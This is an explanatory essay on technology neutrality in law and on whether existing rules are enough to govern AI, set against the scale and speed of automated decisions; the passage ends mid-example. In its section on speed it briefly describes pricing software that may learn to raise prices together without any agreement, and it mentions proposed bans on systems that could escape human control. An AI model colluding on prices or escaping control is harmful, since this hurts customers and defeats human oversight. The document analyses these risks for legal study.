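# Technology neutrality in law and the scale and speed of AI decisions

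## What does it mean for a law to be technology-neutral?

Technology neutrality is the principle that law should regulate conduct and its effects without favouring, burdening or naming a particular technology. For example, someone who lies to a pensioner to get her savings commits fraud whether the lie goes by letter, by telephone or through software that writes and sends the messages. The offence depends on the deception and what the deceiver gains by it, not on the medium. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, is similarly broad. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015) gives it as an example of a neutral rule, because the Commission can apply it to a new product or business model without worrying that it has overstepped its jurisdiction.

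Many governments and lawyers argue that AI needs few new rules because existing rules govern acts, not tools. The argument is hardest to defend in fields where machines have greatly increased the number of decisions or cut the time they take, such as securities trading, the removal of online content, surveillance and military targeting. The old law may apply there as written, but whether anyone can still comply with it, and whether it still protects the people it used to protect, are separate questions. People easily confuse these questions because "neutral" has had several meanings since policymakers adopted the word in the 1990s.

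### Paper contracts and telephone networks

The principle has two origins, one in electronic commerce and one in telecommunications, and they started from different problems.

In commerce, many legal systems required a "writing" or an "original" before a document had legal effect, and an electronic message could not, or might not, qualify. In 1996 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Electronic Commerce to help states remove such obstacles. In July 1997 the Clinton White House issued its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which warned that internet regulation would probably be outmoded by the time governments enacted it, "especially to the extent such regulations are technology-specific". It advised that rules should "neither require nor assume a particular technology". The word "assume" is important because it covers the older rules on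 writings and originals, whose drafters had taken paper for granted without intending to ban electronic contracts.

In *Toward a Uniform Commercial Legal Framework for Global Electronic Transactions*, Pincus (2000), then general counsel of the US Commerce Department, explained why technology neutrality matters for electronic signatures. A party can show consent with a typed name, an agreed code word, a facsimile of a handwritten signature or a cryptographic signature. Some legislatures recognised electronic signatures in general, while others set technical requirements for one method and often presumed that contracts signed that way were binding. Pincus objected to the second approach because most companies authenticated each other inside their own closed systems (the three big American car makers were building one for more than 15,000 suppliers), and a law favouring one method cast doubt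 on all the others.

In telecoms, the problem was unequal treatment. European regulators had kept separate rules for the telephone, cable and mobile networks, but digitisation now let the same service travel over any of them. After a review in 1999, the EU put all transmission networks under one framework. Lawyers still quote the definition in *Directive 2002/21/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), under which regulation is neutral if it "neither imposes nor discriminates in favour of" any one technology. Article 8 obliged national regulators to take "the utmost account" of the desirability of such regulation. In 2009 legislators extended neutrality to radio licences, so that an operator with a second-generation mobile licence could, with the regulator's permission, use it to run a fourth-generation network.

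The phrase carried over into later policy debates. Almost two decades after the White House framework, the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, filed a *Public Interest Comment* on the "internet of things", meaning everyday devices with a network connection. It recommended keeping the framework's first four principles and replacing "the Internet" with "IoT" throughout.

### Wording, equal treatment and balance

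Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that advocates of technology neutrality used the term in different senses, and wrote that legislators' consensus in favor of it had developed "in an almost complete absence of any clear understanding" of what it meant. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, had already treated the principle as one of several policy one-liners that needed closer analysis. The three meanings that matter most here are neutral wording, equal treatment of competing technologies, and preservation of the balance of interests that a law struck.

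A law with neutral wording names no technology, so it can cover tools its drafters never imagined. Koops thinks the principle is most useful in this sense, as advice to legislators to keep laws general rather than tied to specific technologies, to the extent that this helps the laws last and leaves their requirements clear. Reed later called a similar idea "technology indifference". According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, he means trying to define a rule so that it applies equally well whatever technology people use, and he distinguishes this from the earlier choice of which legal principles should govern online activity.

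Judges sometimes read a law more broadly than its drafters worded it. Leenes, a professor of regulation by technology at Tilburg University, describes how the Dutch Supreme Court applied an old property provision to electricity. The judges looked to the provision's purpose, which was to protect an owner's assets. They held that electricity deserved the same protection because people can control, transfer and accumulate it, and it has value.

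Equal treatment differs from neutral wording because it concerns a law's effects in a market. A neutrally worded law can still burden one technology more than its rival. *Technological Neutrality in the EC Regulatory Framework for Electronic Communications* (Kamecke and Körber, 2008) gives an example. The European Commission's list of markets that might need regulation included "metallic loops", the copper lines that run to homes. To make the entry neutral, the Commission deleted the word "metallic". Kamecke and Körber object that the word had never expressed a preference for copper. It identified the bottleneck that justified regulation, which was the network that the incumbents had supposedly inherited. Without the word, the entry also covered fibre, though nobody had yet shown that fibre needed the same control. They think the principle is best served by less regulation, a political view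 that not every reader of the Directive will share, but their point about the deleted word does not depend on it.

Equal treatment does not require identical rules. Kamecke and Körber read the Directive as banning only unjustified distinctions, and note that Germany exempted new internet telephone services from providing emergency calls until the end of 2008. Maxwell and Bourreau add that European regulators applied the same economic test to every network but imposed access duties on copper that they did not impose on other networks.

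The remaining meaning comes from copyright. Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, a study based mainly on decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada, treats a copyright statute as a settlement between groups with opposed interests. Authors control some uses of their work so that they have a reason to create, and the public keeps enough freedom to read, learn and build on it. A new technology can upset that settlement even when the wording of the statute stays the same. For Craig, neutrality means trying to keep the settlement steady, which may require changing how the law applies. Craig calls the opposite attitude "technology blindness", in which judges apply the same text to old and new tools, disregard the differences between them, and get very different results over time. Craig's idea of neutrality owes something to the American scholar Orin Kerr, who described courts adjusting the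 limits on police searches to restore an earlier balance that technology had disturbed.

*CBC v SODRAC*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2015, shows how a law's wording can stay neutral while new technology upsets the balance the law struck. Canadian law gives the copyright owner the right to reproduce a work "in any material form", wording that isn't tied to any technology. A broadcaster with analogue equipment made a handful of incidental copies of a piece of music on its way to air. Digital production systems make vastly more, though the copies still serve only to produce a licensed broadcast. The majority held that these copies engaged the reproduction right because the plain language of the statute covered them, and neutrality "cannot change the express terms of the Copyright Act".

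The programme and the broadcaster's activity had stayed the same, but the way the machines worked had increased the number of copies. Because the law attached a right to each copy, the owner's control grew with that number. Justice Abella argued in dissent that the essential character of broadcasting had not changed, and that incidental copies should not attract separate royalties. Craig agrees with the dissent. The majority offered a partial remedy by requiring the board that sets royalties to compare the value each technology gives its user, and to set equal royalties where the value is the same. Craig thinks neutrality should be considered earlier, in deciding whether the broadcaster needs a licence at all.

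The majority's position is defensible, because judges who read exceptions into plain words are doing a legislature's work, and somebody has to say what the original balance was before anyone can restore it. Critics complain that Craig's kind of neutrality gives no practical guidance for the next case. Craig concedes that it dictates no particular answer, but defends it as a way of identifying the right question, which is what the law should recognise now, given its purpose. That seems a fair defence, though it leaves open who should answer the question.

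In an earlier Canadian case, from 2012, the same court had to judge how much music Bell Canada was using when it streamed short samples to its customers. The court refused to count the total number of streams, because digital services generate larger totals than older ones and counting them would have put digital services at a disadvantage. To treat both kinds of service equally, the judges looked at each use by itself. This approach was probably right for music samples, where the volume did little harm, but it would be a poor guide where the harm comes from the volume.

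So two people can disagree about whether existing law "covers" a new machine and both be correct, because one means that the law's wording applies to it and the other doubts that the law still has the same effect. The legal scholar Brad Greenberg has argued against neutrality altogether because it assumes that old laws suit new technologies. Craig answers that this is a sound objection to neutral wording and, to a large extent, to equal treatment, but that anyone who wants to preserve the balance must be ready to adapt the law, sometimes in ways specific to one technology. Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013) reach a similar conclusion about data protection, where they find that neutral law can need technology-specific law to compensate for what a new tool has changed.

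### Rules and standards

A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, fixes the answer in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves it to judgement in each case. The speed limit mentions no kind of engine, so a rule can be entirely neutral in its wording. But a rule needs something to measure, and what is easy to measure is often a feature of current equipment, such as an ink signature or a copper line. When the equipment changes, the rule applies to the wrong things or to nothing. Drafters who want a law to last therefore use words like "reasonable" and "feasible", which tie the duty to what a careful person could do with the tools available.

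Engineers and regulators face a related choice between design standards and performance standards. A design standard prescribes a component, while a performance standard prescribes a result, such as a ceiling on radio interference, and leaves the means to the company. Maxwell and Bourreau generally favour performance standards because they go out of date less quickly and do not lock in one supplier's solution. But they acknowledge that performance standards are harder and more expensive for regulators to verify. They also note that a small company can easily tell whether it has installed a required part, but may have to guess which technology will achieve a required result. Maxwell and Bourreau suggest that performance standards may be the wrong instrument for nuclear power plants, where the danger is great and verification is difficult.

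Koops describes the same tension as a trade-off between a law's durability and legal certainty, and thinks legislators can ease it by combining abstract and concrete rules and reviewing the mix periodically. A statute might require "appropriate security", while a regulation under it lists the measures that currently qualify.

The meaning of open words such as "feasible" also shifts with practice, which matters more as machines speed up. Better sensors can make more checking feasible, and the law then requires more of it. But if everyone in a field starts working too fast to check, people will be tempted to say that checking is no longer feasible, which would lower the standard. Neither change would be visible in the text of the law.

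### Duties about cases and duties about systems

A case-by-case duty arises with every decision. For example, a judge must hear each defendant, and under the law of war an attacker must do everything feasible to verify each target. A system duty covers how an organisation designs, tests, limits and monitors a whole process. One example is data protection by design, which Hildebrandt and Tielemans examined while it was still a proposal in EU law. It governs how organisations build systems that handle personal data, before any particular person's data goes through them.

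The choice between a case-by-case duty and a system duty changes what counts as a breach. Under a case-by-case duty, one careless decision is enough, and the person it harmed can complain about it. Under a system duty, a single error may not prove a breach, because even a sound process makes some mistakes. However, an organisation can break a system duty before anyone is harmed, by using an untested process. This lets an authority step in early, but the individual may lose the assurance that somebody considered their case.

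The pressure to move from a case-by-case duty to a system duty comes from the volume of decisions. The work under a case-by-case duty grows with every decision, whereas much of the work under a system duty falls at the start. Tim Wu, an American law professor, has argued that conventional adjudication is too slow and clumsy for the speed and scale of online information, and that automated systems may be taking its place in social media moderation. Sylvain (2019), in *Recovering Tech's Humanity*, sums up Wu's attitude to this change as "just as well".

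A computer can apply a rule such as "reject any order above a set price" a million times a day, because the rule leaves nothing to judge. High volume is a problem for standards that call for human judgement in each case, such as whether a post is defamatory, a search was reasonable or an attack would do too much harm to civilians, because people need time to decide. Neutral drafting tends to produce duties of this sort, since open wording lets an old law cover a new tool, and many older duties developed around single decisions that a person made at a person's pace. The laws whose wording adapts most easily to new machines may therefore include those whose duties are hardest to perform once the machines are in use.

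## Why might existing rules be enough for AI?

People who think existing rules are enough for AI regard open wording as the law's main strength. The fullest recent defence of their view, the sufficiency argument, comes from Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*. He is a law professor at the University of Nebraska who writes against the many calls to "future-proof" the law against AI. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

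1. An act is unlawful because of the wrong and the harm it does, whatever tool a person uses.
2. AI systems do things that the law already knows, such as defaming, injuring and deceiving people.
3. Open standards, such as reasonable care, adjust to new facts as courts apply them.
4. Laws written for one technology age badly, and the industry they regulate can shape them to suit itself.
5. New law for a technology should therefore be rare, modest and general.

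Dickinson accepts that new technology often requires some legal adjustment, but he thinks lawyers can usually make it by working out how the technology fits an existing rule, without changing the rule.

### The act and the tool

Someone who threatens a woman and takes her property commits the same wrongs whether the weapon is a sword or a 3D-printed gun. Dickinson sees those wrongs as frightening the owner and depriving her of her property. Some courts have also extended the old tort of conversion, which covers taking or misusing another person's property, to digital property.

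Frank Easterbrook, a US appeals judge, made a related point about legal education in his 1996 essay *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*. Courts have decided many cases about horses, including sales, kicks, races and veterinary care. Easterbrook thought a course that collected these cases would be shallow, because they have little in common except the animal, and that students would learn more from contract and tort. He thought the same about courses on internet law. The essay only partly supports the first premise, because it is about what law schools should teach, and legislatures do write special rules for horse racing.

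The passenger lift is Dickinson's best historical example. The first department store to install one, in New York in 1857, removed it because customers refused to ride in it. People hurt in lifts asked courts to treat the machines as special. In 1880 a New York court declined to hold that a lift was a nuisance in itself, and in 1895 a Wisconsin court refused to class lifts as "imminently dangerous". Judges mostly applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care and asked whether the owner had used suitable materials and made the lift reasonably safe.

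However, although general law applied to the Wisconsin plaintiff's claim, he lost because it then required him to have a contract with the lift's manufacturer. Defenders of general rules can point out that judges later relaxed this requirement for all products without needing a law about lifts, but the change took decades.

Legislatures also passed lift statutes, some of which required safety clutches and automatic doors. It's hard to see those statutes as a mistake, and Dickinson does not quite say they were. His main worry, which he puts in a footnote, is that setting safety standards invites lobbying and locks in designs that will soon be out of date. He is less worried that legislators will choose unwise standards. So his case against technology-specific law depends more on the fourth premise than on the first.

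### Familiar acts by unfamiliar machines

For the second premise, Dickinson considers three kinds of harm, starting with defamation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes produce false and damaging statements about real people. ChatGPT wrongly described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison for bribery, and Meta's Llama wrongly placed the American activist Robby Starbuck at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021.

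Following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, Dickinson argues that ordinary defamation law deals with such cases, because it has never required a person to compose the words. It requires somebody to publish a defamatory statement with some degree of fault, usually at least negligence. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company could be liable for libel after its directory misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear", even though nobody had meant to write that. On this view, an AI company is liable if a defective design caused the libel, or if the company learns of the libel and keeps publishing it when it could correct it.

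Deception is a simpler case for existing rules. Many websites use "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as countdown timers for sales that have no time limit or hidden, pre-ticked boxes for subscriptions. Fraud law covers the outright lies, and the Federal Trade Commission already uses its power over deceptive practices to act against misleading designs.

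Critics of the AI industry also use the premise that existing rules cover AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper on public hostility to AI, lists copyright among the existing laws that people can use against AI products. It notes that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to the largest known copyright settlement. The argument that existing law is enough therefore need not favor AI companies, since people can already enforce that law against them.

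The obvious difficulty is that a duty can cover an accident without helping the victim. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause might be a line of code, the data that trained the system or an unforeseeable interaction between its parts, and perhaps nobody can tell which. The victim has to prove fault and can't. Dickinson concedes that negligence law and design-defect law "strain" in such cases, and offers a menu of ways to cope:

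- Courts could leave the loss where it falls, on the ground that not every accident is somebody's wrong, and people could insure themselves against it.
- They could apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old doctrine under which a court presumes carelessness if accidents of that kind ordinarily happen only through carelessness. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly, a judge let the claims go ahead although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug.
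- They could impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.
- They could adopt a test from the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of everyone, human or machine, who does the same task.

Diamantis's test gets stricter as machines do more of the work. Suppose human drivers cause four injuries per million miles and automated cars cause two on average. If each group drives half the miles, the overall average is three, and a system that causes 2.5 injuries passes. If automated cars drive nine-tenths of the miles, the overall average falls to 2.2, and the same system fails.

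The menu shows that the problem is familiar and that judges have tools for it, but its items give opposite results. The victim pays under the first, and the company pays under the third. Choosing between them is a substantive decision about who should bear the cost of AI accidents, whoever makes it. Once a court has replaced a fault requirement with strict liability, a reader may doubt whether "existing law is enough" still describes what happened. Dickinson would probably answer that courts have been arguing about fault and strict liability since Roman times, so the choice is an old one even if the facts are new.

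### Courts, legislators and what they can know

The third premise concerns who should make these adjustments. Dickinson relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge a society needs for good decisions is scattered among its members and that no central body can collect it. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would need to understand the sensors and the software. They would also need to know how people in different places weigh risk against convenience, which people often don't know themselves until they have to choose. Dickinson uses alcohol as a warning, because scientists still disagree after a century of research about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health.

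This uncertainty is why Dickinson prefers standards to rules. A judge applying a standard has the facts of a real dispute and two parties who each have a reason to bring out the evidence. Rules have advantages too. From 1995 to 1998, Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and Dickinson agrees that most drivers prefer a posted number. But he thinks rules are too hard to revise when the facts change quickly.

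One problem with this argument is that openly worded laws also become outdated. Congress tried to draft the US Copyright Act of 1976 in technology-neutral terms, but home video recorders and then digital streaming still produced disputes that nobody had foreseen. Dickinson uses this example to show how slowly lawmaking moves, but it seems to count just as much against the idea that neutral drafting keeps laws from becoming outdated.

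The other is that judges can adapt the law only in cases that reach them. In July 2025 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began an inquiry into whether existing law protects people against harm from AI. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee found that people often do not know AI is affecting them, and that the systems are so opaque that it is unclear why they produced a result. Someone who never learns that software flagged her for disciplinary action won't sue over it, so no judge will be able to adapt the law to her case.

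A defender of the common law can say that old doctrines create disclosure duties too, and that regulators can investigate where individuals can't. The defender can also argue that legislatures, like courts, are slow and ill-informed, so the fact that courts miss some cases does not prove that a statute would do better. Dickinson uses the economist Harold Demsetz's phrase "nirvana fallacy" for the mistake of comparing real courts with an imaginary, well-informed legislature.

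### Laws that name their technology

The best-known part of the argument is that technology-specific laws go wrong. Dickinson finds a pattern in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church first praised the printing press as a "divine art" and later drew up an index of forbidden books. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile crime, the Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a restrictive code to avoid regulation. There were also odd laws about lifts. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute (a little over two miles an hour), and Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

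These stories show that legislators can panic. But Dickinson picked them because they went badly, and a fair test would also need to count the technology-specific laws that worked.

His most detailed example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to catch hackers who broke into government and financial systems. The Act punished people who accessed a computer without authorization or who "exceeded authorized access". Congress later extended it to any "protected computer", which covers practically every computer on the internet, and let private parties sue. As computers and phones became common, employers set policies on how staff could use them. On a broad reading of the Act, an employee who checked social media at work against company policy had broken a federal anti-hacking law. Companies began to use the Act in ordinary business disputes, and prosecutors could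 apply it to almost any misconduct that involved a computer.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act only in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had looked up a licence plate for private reasons in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held, six to three, that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information that is off limits to them, not by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. The majority warned that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of otherwise law-abiding people.

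Dickinson concludes that even a narrow law can come to govern, badly, far more conduct than its drafters had in mind. Yet the Act is an awkward example for him, because the phrase that caused the trouble, "authorized access", stretched because it was general. It named no particular machine or method of intrusion. The law aged badly partly because it applied only to computers, which made it technology-specific, and partly because its key term left so much to judgement. The best reply in defence of existing rules is that ordinary law already protected people's property, so Congress didn't need a special offence. But the courts took 35 years to settle what the offence meant, which gives little confidence that they adapt quickly.

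Another concern about new rules is capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Companies that stand to gain or lose a great deal will lobby hard, while each member of the public has little at stake. Legislators who don't understand a technology also have to ask the companies that do. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy statute. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried through their own bill to head it off. Industry lobbyists softened the bill, and the state's own assessment was that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the cost of complying. He grants that the statute still expanded people's rights and prompted other places to consider similar laws.

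Capture is a real risk, probably greater in AI than in most industries because so few people outside the companies have the necessary knowledge. One objection is that general law offers no escape, since companies can lobby against funding for the agencies that enforce it, and rich defendants can outspend the people who sue them. An open standard also gives enforcers wide discretion, which Dickinson elsewhere treats as a danger in itself because officials may use it against people they dislike. He replies that a rule that binds everyone gives each lobby less to bargain for, whereas every special statute reopens questions that general law had settled.

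### Harm first and law afterwards

From this, Dickinson concludes that inventors should be free to innovate without permission by default, and that the law should respond through lawsuits and public enforcement once a technology has hurt somebody. He stresses that caution also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, people blame the agency, but if it delays a good drug, nobody can name the patients who would have lived.

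The conclusion is weakest for harms that nobody can undo or that spread before anyone can respond, and the article offers little on these. Dickinson writes at length about how quickly technology changes and how slowly legislatures follow, but that is a separate issue from how many decisions a machine makes and how fast it makes them. Volume comes up mainly in his account of the printing press. By the time the English Crown's officers had found a seditious pamphlet and caught the printer, countless copies might already be in circulation. Punishment therefore no longer deterred printers, and the Crown began requiring them to obtain a licence before publication. Dickinson rightly tells this story as a warning about censorship, but the officers had also run into a practical limit on remedies that come after the harm, one that would have existed even if their motives had been better.

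Dickinson's AI examples avoid the problem of scale because a court can take them one at a time: one libel, one crash or one misleading website. He mentions that a faulty map might send a whole fleet of automated taxis into a dangerous area, but he treats this as a question of how to trace fault. A defender of existing rules could more usefully point out that if one flaw causes a thousand accidents, a court can examine the design once, as existing product law already allows. Dickinson does not consider whether this would work for duties judged case by case.

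### Australia and Britain

Australia's government has acted on the argument. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended that ministers pause the proposal until they had reviewed existing law for gaps. In December 2025 the government dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan and left regulators to apply existing, largely technology-neutral laws in their own fields. It also promised to open an AI Safety Institute in early 2026 to assess advanced systems and advise on gaps in the law.

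Ed Husic, who had proposed the guardrails as industry minister before losing the post, had argued for a single AI act covering the whole economy. An earlier Senate inquiry had also heard doubts. In a chapter from that inquiry, the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the Law Council of Australia distinguished the foreseeable risks of AI from risks that may come to light only later. By Dickinson's reasoning, the unforeseeable risks are a reason to wait, since nobody can write good rules for them. But they also give legislators a reason to make companies test their systems and report incidents, which they can do without knowing what the tests will find.

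Britain has taken much the same approach with less conviction. It has no general AI statute and relies on laws about data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but no bill followed. Regulators gave the Joint Committee some support for the existing arrangement. Computer Weekly reported them as saying that the Equality Act largely covered discrimination by AI, and that their problem was a lack of money and staff. They also said that their powers were technology-neutral and applied to AI only when someone used it.

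The Joint Committee on Human Rights saw this last point as one of the main defects of British law. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its 14 September announcement of the report, it objected that the duty often falls on the wrong party, because the law makes the users of a system responsible and leaves its designers largely alone. Regulators can't test a system before release or block one that is too dangerous, and developers deal with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily. The committee agreed with the second premise to the extent that many laws may already apply to AI, though it called the result "patchy and confused". Its objection is weaker against Dickinson, because the American product and defamation law he relies on does reach the company that designed the system, but his argument may not work in other legal systems.

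The Joint Committee on Human Rights also raised the issue of scale, which is missing from his article. It warned that because so many people use AI and it works so fast, harm may happen "at a huge scale and very quickly". Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reported that witnesses had earlier told the committee the British approach would fail to deal with such harms.

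The committee made twenty formal recommendations. The most important were:

- An AI Bill that sorts systems by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones.
- Bans on some uses, including subliminal techniques and software that infers emotions, and on very powerful systems that could escape human control.
- Approval in advance for other systems that pose a high risk to human rights.
- Duties on everyone in the supply chain, developers included, to look for and prevent harm.
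- An obligation to tell people when a system with significant effects on them is in use, and what it is for.
- Stronger data protection rules on automated decisions.
- A single independent regulator with the power to impose sanctions.

Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee wanted broad principles in the statute and the detail in codes of practice that officials can update quickly. This partly addresses the worry that laws become outdated. Dickinson, however, opposes approval in advance, and would expect it to favour large companies that can afford the paperwork.

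Two days after the report, a government spokesperson told Business Quarter that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". The following week Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This is quite different from the Australian position, but it does not commit the government to any action.

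The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own findings, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The gaps it identified included the lack of powers to access AI models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems. The government had two months to answer the Joint Committee. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments, and the group has joined others in writing to the Prime Minister to object.

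## What do scale and speed change in a legal duty?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights was worried about how many people AI might harm and how quickly. Neither concern shows by itself that a law has failed. If a thousand people commit fraud instead of ten, the existing offence still covers each of them, and the police mainly need more officers. But greater scale or speed sometimes changes what a duty achieves, or whether anyone can carry it out.

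### More of the same, or something new

The American law professors McKenna and Hartzog write in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (2026) that lawmakers and judges mostly use the word "scale" by intuition, to mean "more". They distinguish "scale is more", where the effects of an activity grow with its amount but stay the same in kind, from "scale is different", where new kinds of effect appear once there is enough of the activity. Vaccination can be an example of both. Each vaccinated person gets some protection, so more vaccinations protect more people. Above a certain vaccination rate, the disease can no longer spread, which also protects people who cannot have the vaccine.

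Many laws treat scale as simply more violations of the same kind. American penalties often multiply a fixed sum by the number of victims, such as $10,000 for each person wiretapped. That works well enough when the thousandth violation does the same harm as the first. McKenna and Hartzog describe four ways the thousandth may differ.

When an activity grows, it can start to affect people who weren't involved in it. A company that records one woman's browsing learns about her, and she can try to refuse. With millions of such records, the company can find patterns and make predictions about people who never gave it any data, and her consent does not protect those people.

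Scale can also create problems that do not exist when numbers are small. One delivery robot on a pavement is a nuisance, while fifty may leave no room to walk. McKenna and Hartzog take a less obvious example from the scholars Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. An employer who rejects applicants for a silly reason does limited harm, because other employers have different quirks. If most employers buy the same software, its quirks can shut the same people out of a whole line of work, even though no single rejection is worse than before.

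Scale can undermine the assumptions that make a single act seem harmless. Anyone may read a public LinkedIn profile and take notes. The American company hiQ used software to collect profiles in bulk and told employers which of their staff seemed likely to leave, a use that people who had polished their profiles probably did not expect.

Finally, scale can change which remedies work. People's right to see and delete their personal data is useful when a few companies hold it, but not when thousands do. A class action, which joins many similar claims in one lawsuit, works well when the same harm happens many times. However, it counts only its members' losses, and nobody in the case has to address the effects on outsiders. This limits the best defense of existing law, which is that a court can examine a faulty design once on behalf of everyone it injured.

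Greater scale does not always favour more regulation, as McKenna and Hartzog stress. A rare act may hurt people because they don't expect it, and they may adapt once it becomes common. When electric cars first appeared, they endangered pedestrians who listened for engines, so regulators required artificial noise. If almost every car were silent, most pedestrians would stop relying on their ears, and the requirement might become much less useful, though blind people would still need it.

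Even so, their main advice leans towards caution. They want lawmakers to "start with scale", which means assuming that a technology will spread and working out the consequences. Dickinson, who defends existing law, could fairly object that many inventions never spread, or spread in forms nobody foresaw, so legislators would often be relying on guesses.

It's also hard to say when "more" has become "different". Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, observes that people tend to choose the description that suits the regulation they already want. Social media moderation could be called "more" because there are more posts, or "different" because there are now too many for people to read.

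Part of the difficulty is that McKenna and Hartzog apply "different" to the effects of an activity and exclude cases where only the legal response changes. But a duty can become impossible to perform even when each act does the same harm as before. This impossibility matters as much for the sufficiency argument as any new kind of harm.

### Protection by inconvenience

Some protections that people took for granted came from the difficulty of finding information, not from the law. *Move Fast and Break Things* (Chesterman 2020), a study of law and speed, gives the example of divorce proceedings. The papers were public, but a single copy sat in a government office, and an employer was unlikely to come across it. Lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity". It disappeared when courts put their records into searchable databases, although the papers were no more public than before.

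Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, had offered a general explanation of such losses. Societies control behaviour by making it difficult or risky, for example with fences or the threat of fines. Some obstacles exist because of the state of technology, without anybody planning them, and Surden calls these "latent structural constraints". To find a stranger's financial details in old court files, for example, a snoop had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the right boxes and read through thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did, so nobody needed a law against it. A new technology that removes such an obstacle also removes the protection it provided.

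Surden compares the result to the repeal of a privacy law. People would have noticed a repeal, but here they lose the same protection without a vote or a debate. He therefore suggests that a new statute may continue an old right, even though it looks like it creates a new one. On Surden's account, things have already changed, whereas people who say existing law is enough tend to assume that without new legislation things stay as they were. Craig similarly wanted judges to preserve the balance that a copyright statute struck.

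Passing a law may not restore all the lost protection, though. Surden contrasts a speed limit, which a driver can break at the risk of a fine, with a car whose computer prevents it from exceeding 100 miles an hour. The inconvenience of searching paper files worked more like the computer. It stopped most snooping in advance without police, whereas a statute can only threaten to punish snoopers who are caught.

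There are two objections to calling these protections rights. One is that the difficulty of searching hindered the journalist who wanted to know whether a judge treated rich and poor litigants alike, as well as the nosy neighbour. Surden accepts this and recommends that any replacement target only the harmful uses. The other is that nobody can be sure what legislators would have done if searching had always been easy. Surden points out that their silence does not show that they chose to leave people unprotected. It also does not show that they would have protected them. His theory works better as a reason to reopen the question than as an answer to it, which is roughly how he uses it. The question is especially pressing in police surveillance, where each observation may be lawful and only the expense used to keep the total low.

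### When the other side reacts at once

Speed can cause trouble even when every act is lawful. Chesterman's clearest example is pricing. A bottle of Coca-Cola cost five cents in the United States from 1886 to 1959, while online prices can now change in milliseconds. Faster price changes often help customers, but they can also remove the incentive to cut prices. If a shop cuts its price and a rival takes a month to notice, the cut may pay off. If the rival's software matches the cut within a second, the shop wins no customers and both shops earn less on each sale. The programs may then find that raising prices together is more profitable.

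Competition law usually requires proof of agreement or coordination between sellers. In 2015 the US Justice Department could charge people who had fixed poster prices on Amazon, because they had agreed to do it and used software to carry out the plan. Without an agreement there may be nothing to prosecute, even though customers pay the same inflated price. Two petrol stations across a road from each other can also keep prices high without communicating, so speed did not create this gap. Fast software probably widens it by letting sellers in much larger markets monitor and respond to each other's prices in the same way.

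Chesterman fears that fast systems may make harm impossible to contain, stop or detect. Information can cross borders before a court can ban it, automated trading can go wrong before a person can intervene, and pricing programs may leave no evidence of collusion. One response is to slow the machines down, as in a proposed rule that would make sellers in some online markets wait about 12 hours before changing a price. Chesterman thinks such delays may be the only way to keep relying on rules designed for people working at human speed. But he thinks they would destroy much of the systems' value and are unsustainable while computers keep getting faster. He expects governments to need new rules and institutions, and some AI systems to help with enforcement.

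Chesterman's claim that slowing down is unsustainable seems too strong. Speed limits survive even though cars can go much faster. A delay can last if the authorities can enforce it and it saves more than it costs, which will vary from market to market. Chesterman considers many of these problems practical, not conceptual, and he adds in a later book chapter, *Speed* (2021), that they also arise with technologies other than AI. If so, a legislature could often deal with them by limiting how fast anyone may act, without mentioning AI.

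### Forty reviewers

To see how scale can affect a legal duty, suppose an office must have a person review each decision before it takes effect. Its 40 reviewers each spend six hours a day on cases, which gives them 14,400 minutes a day in total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
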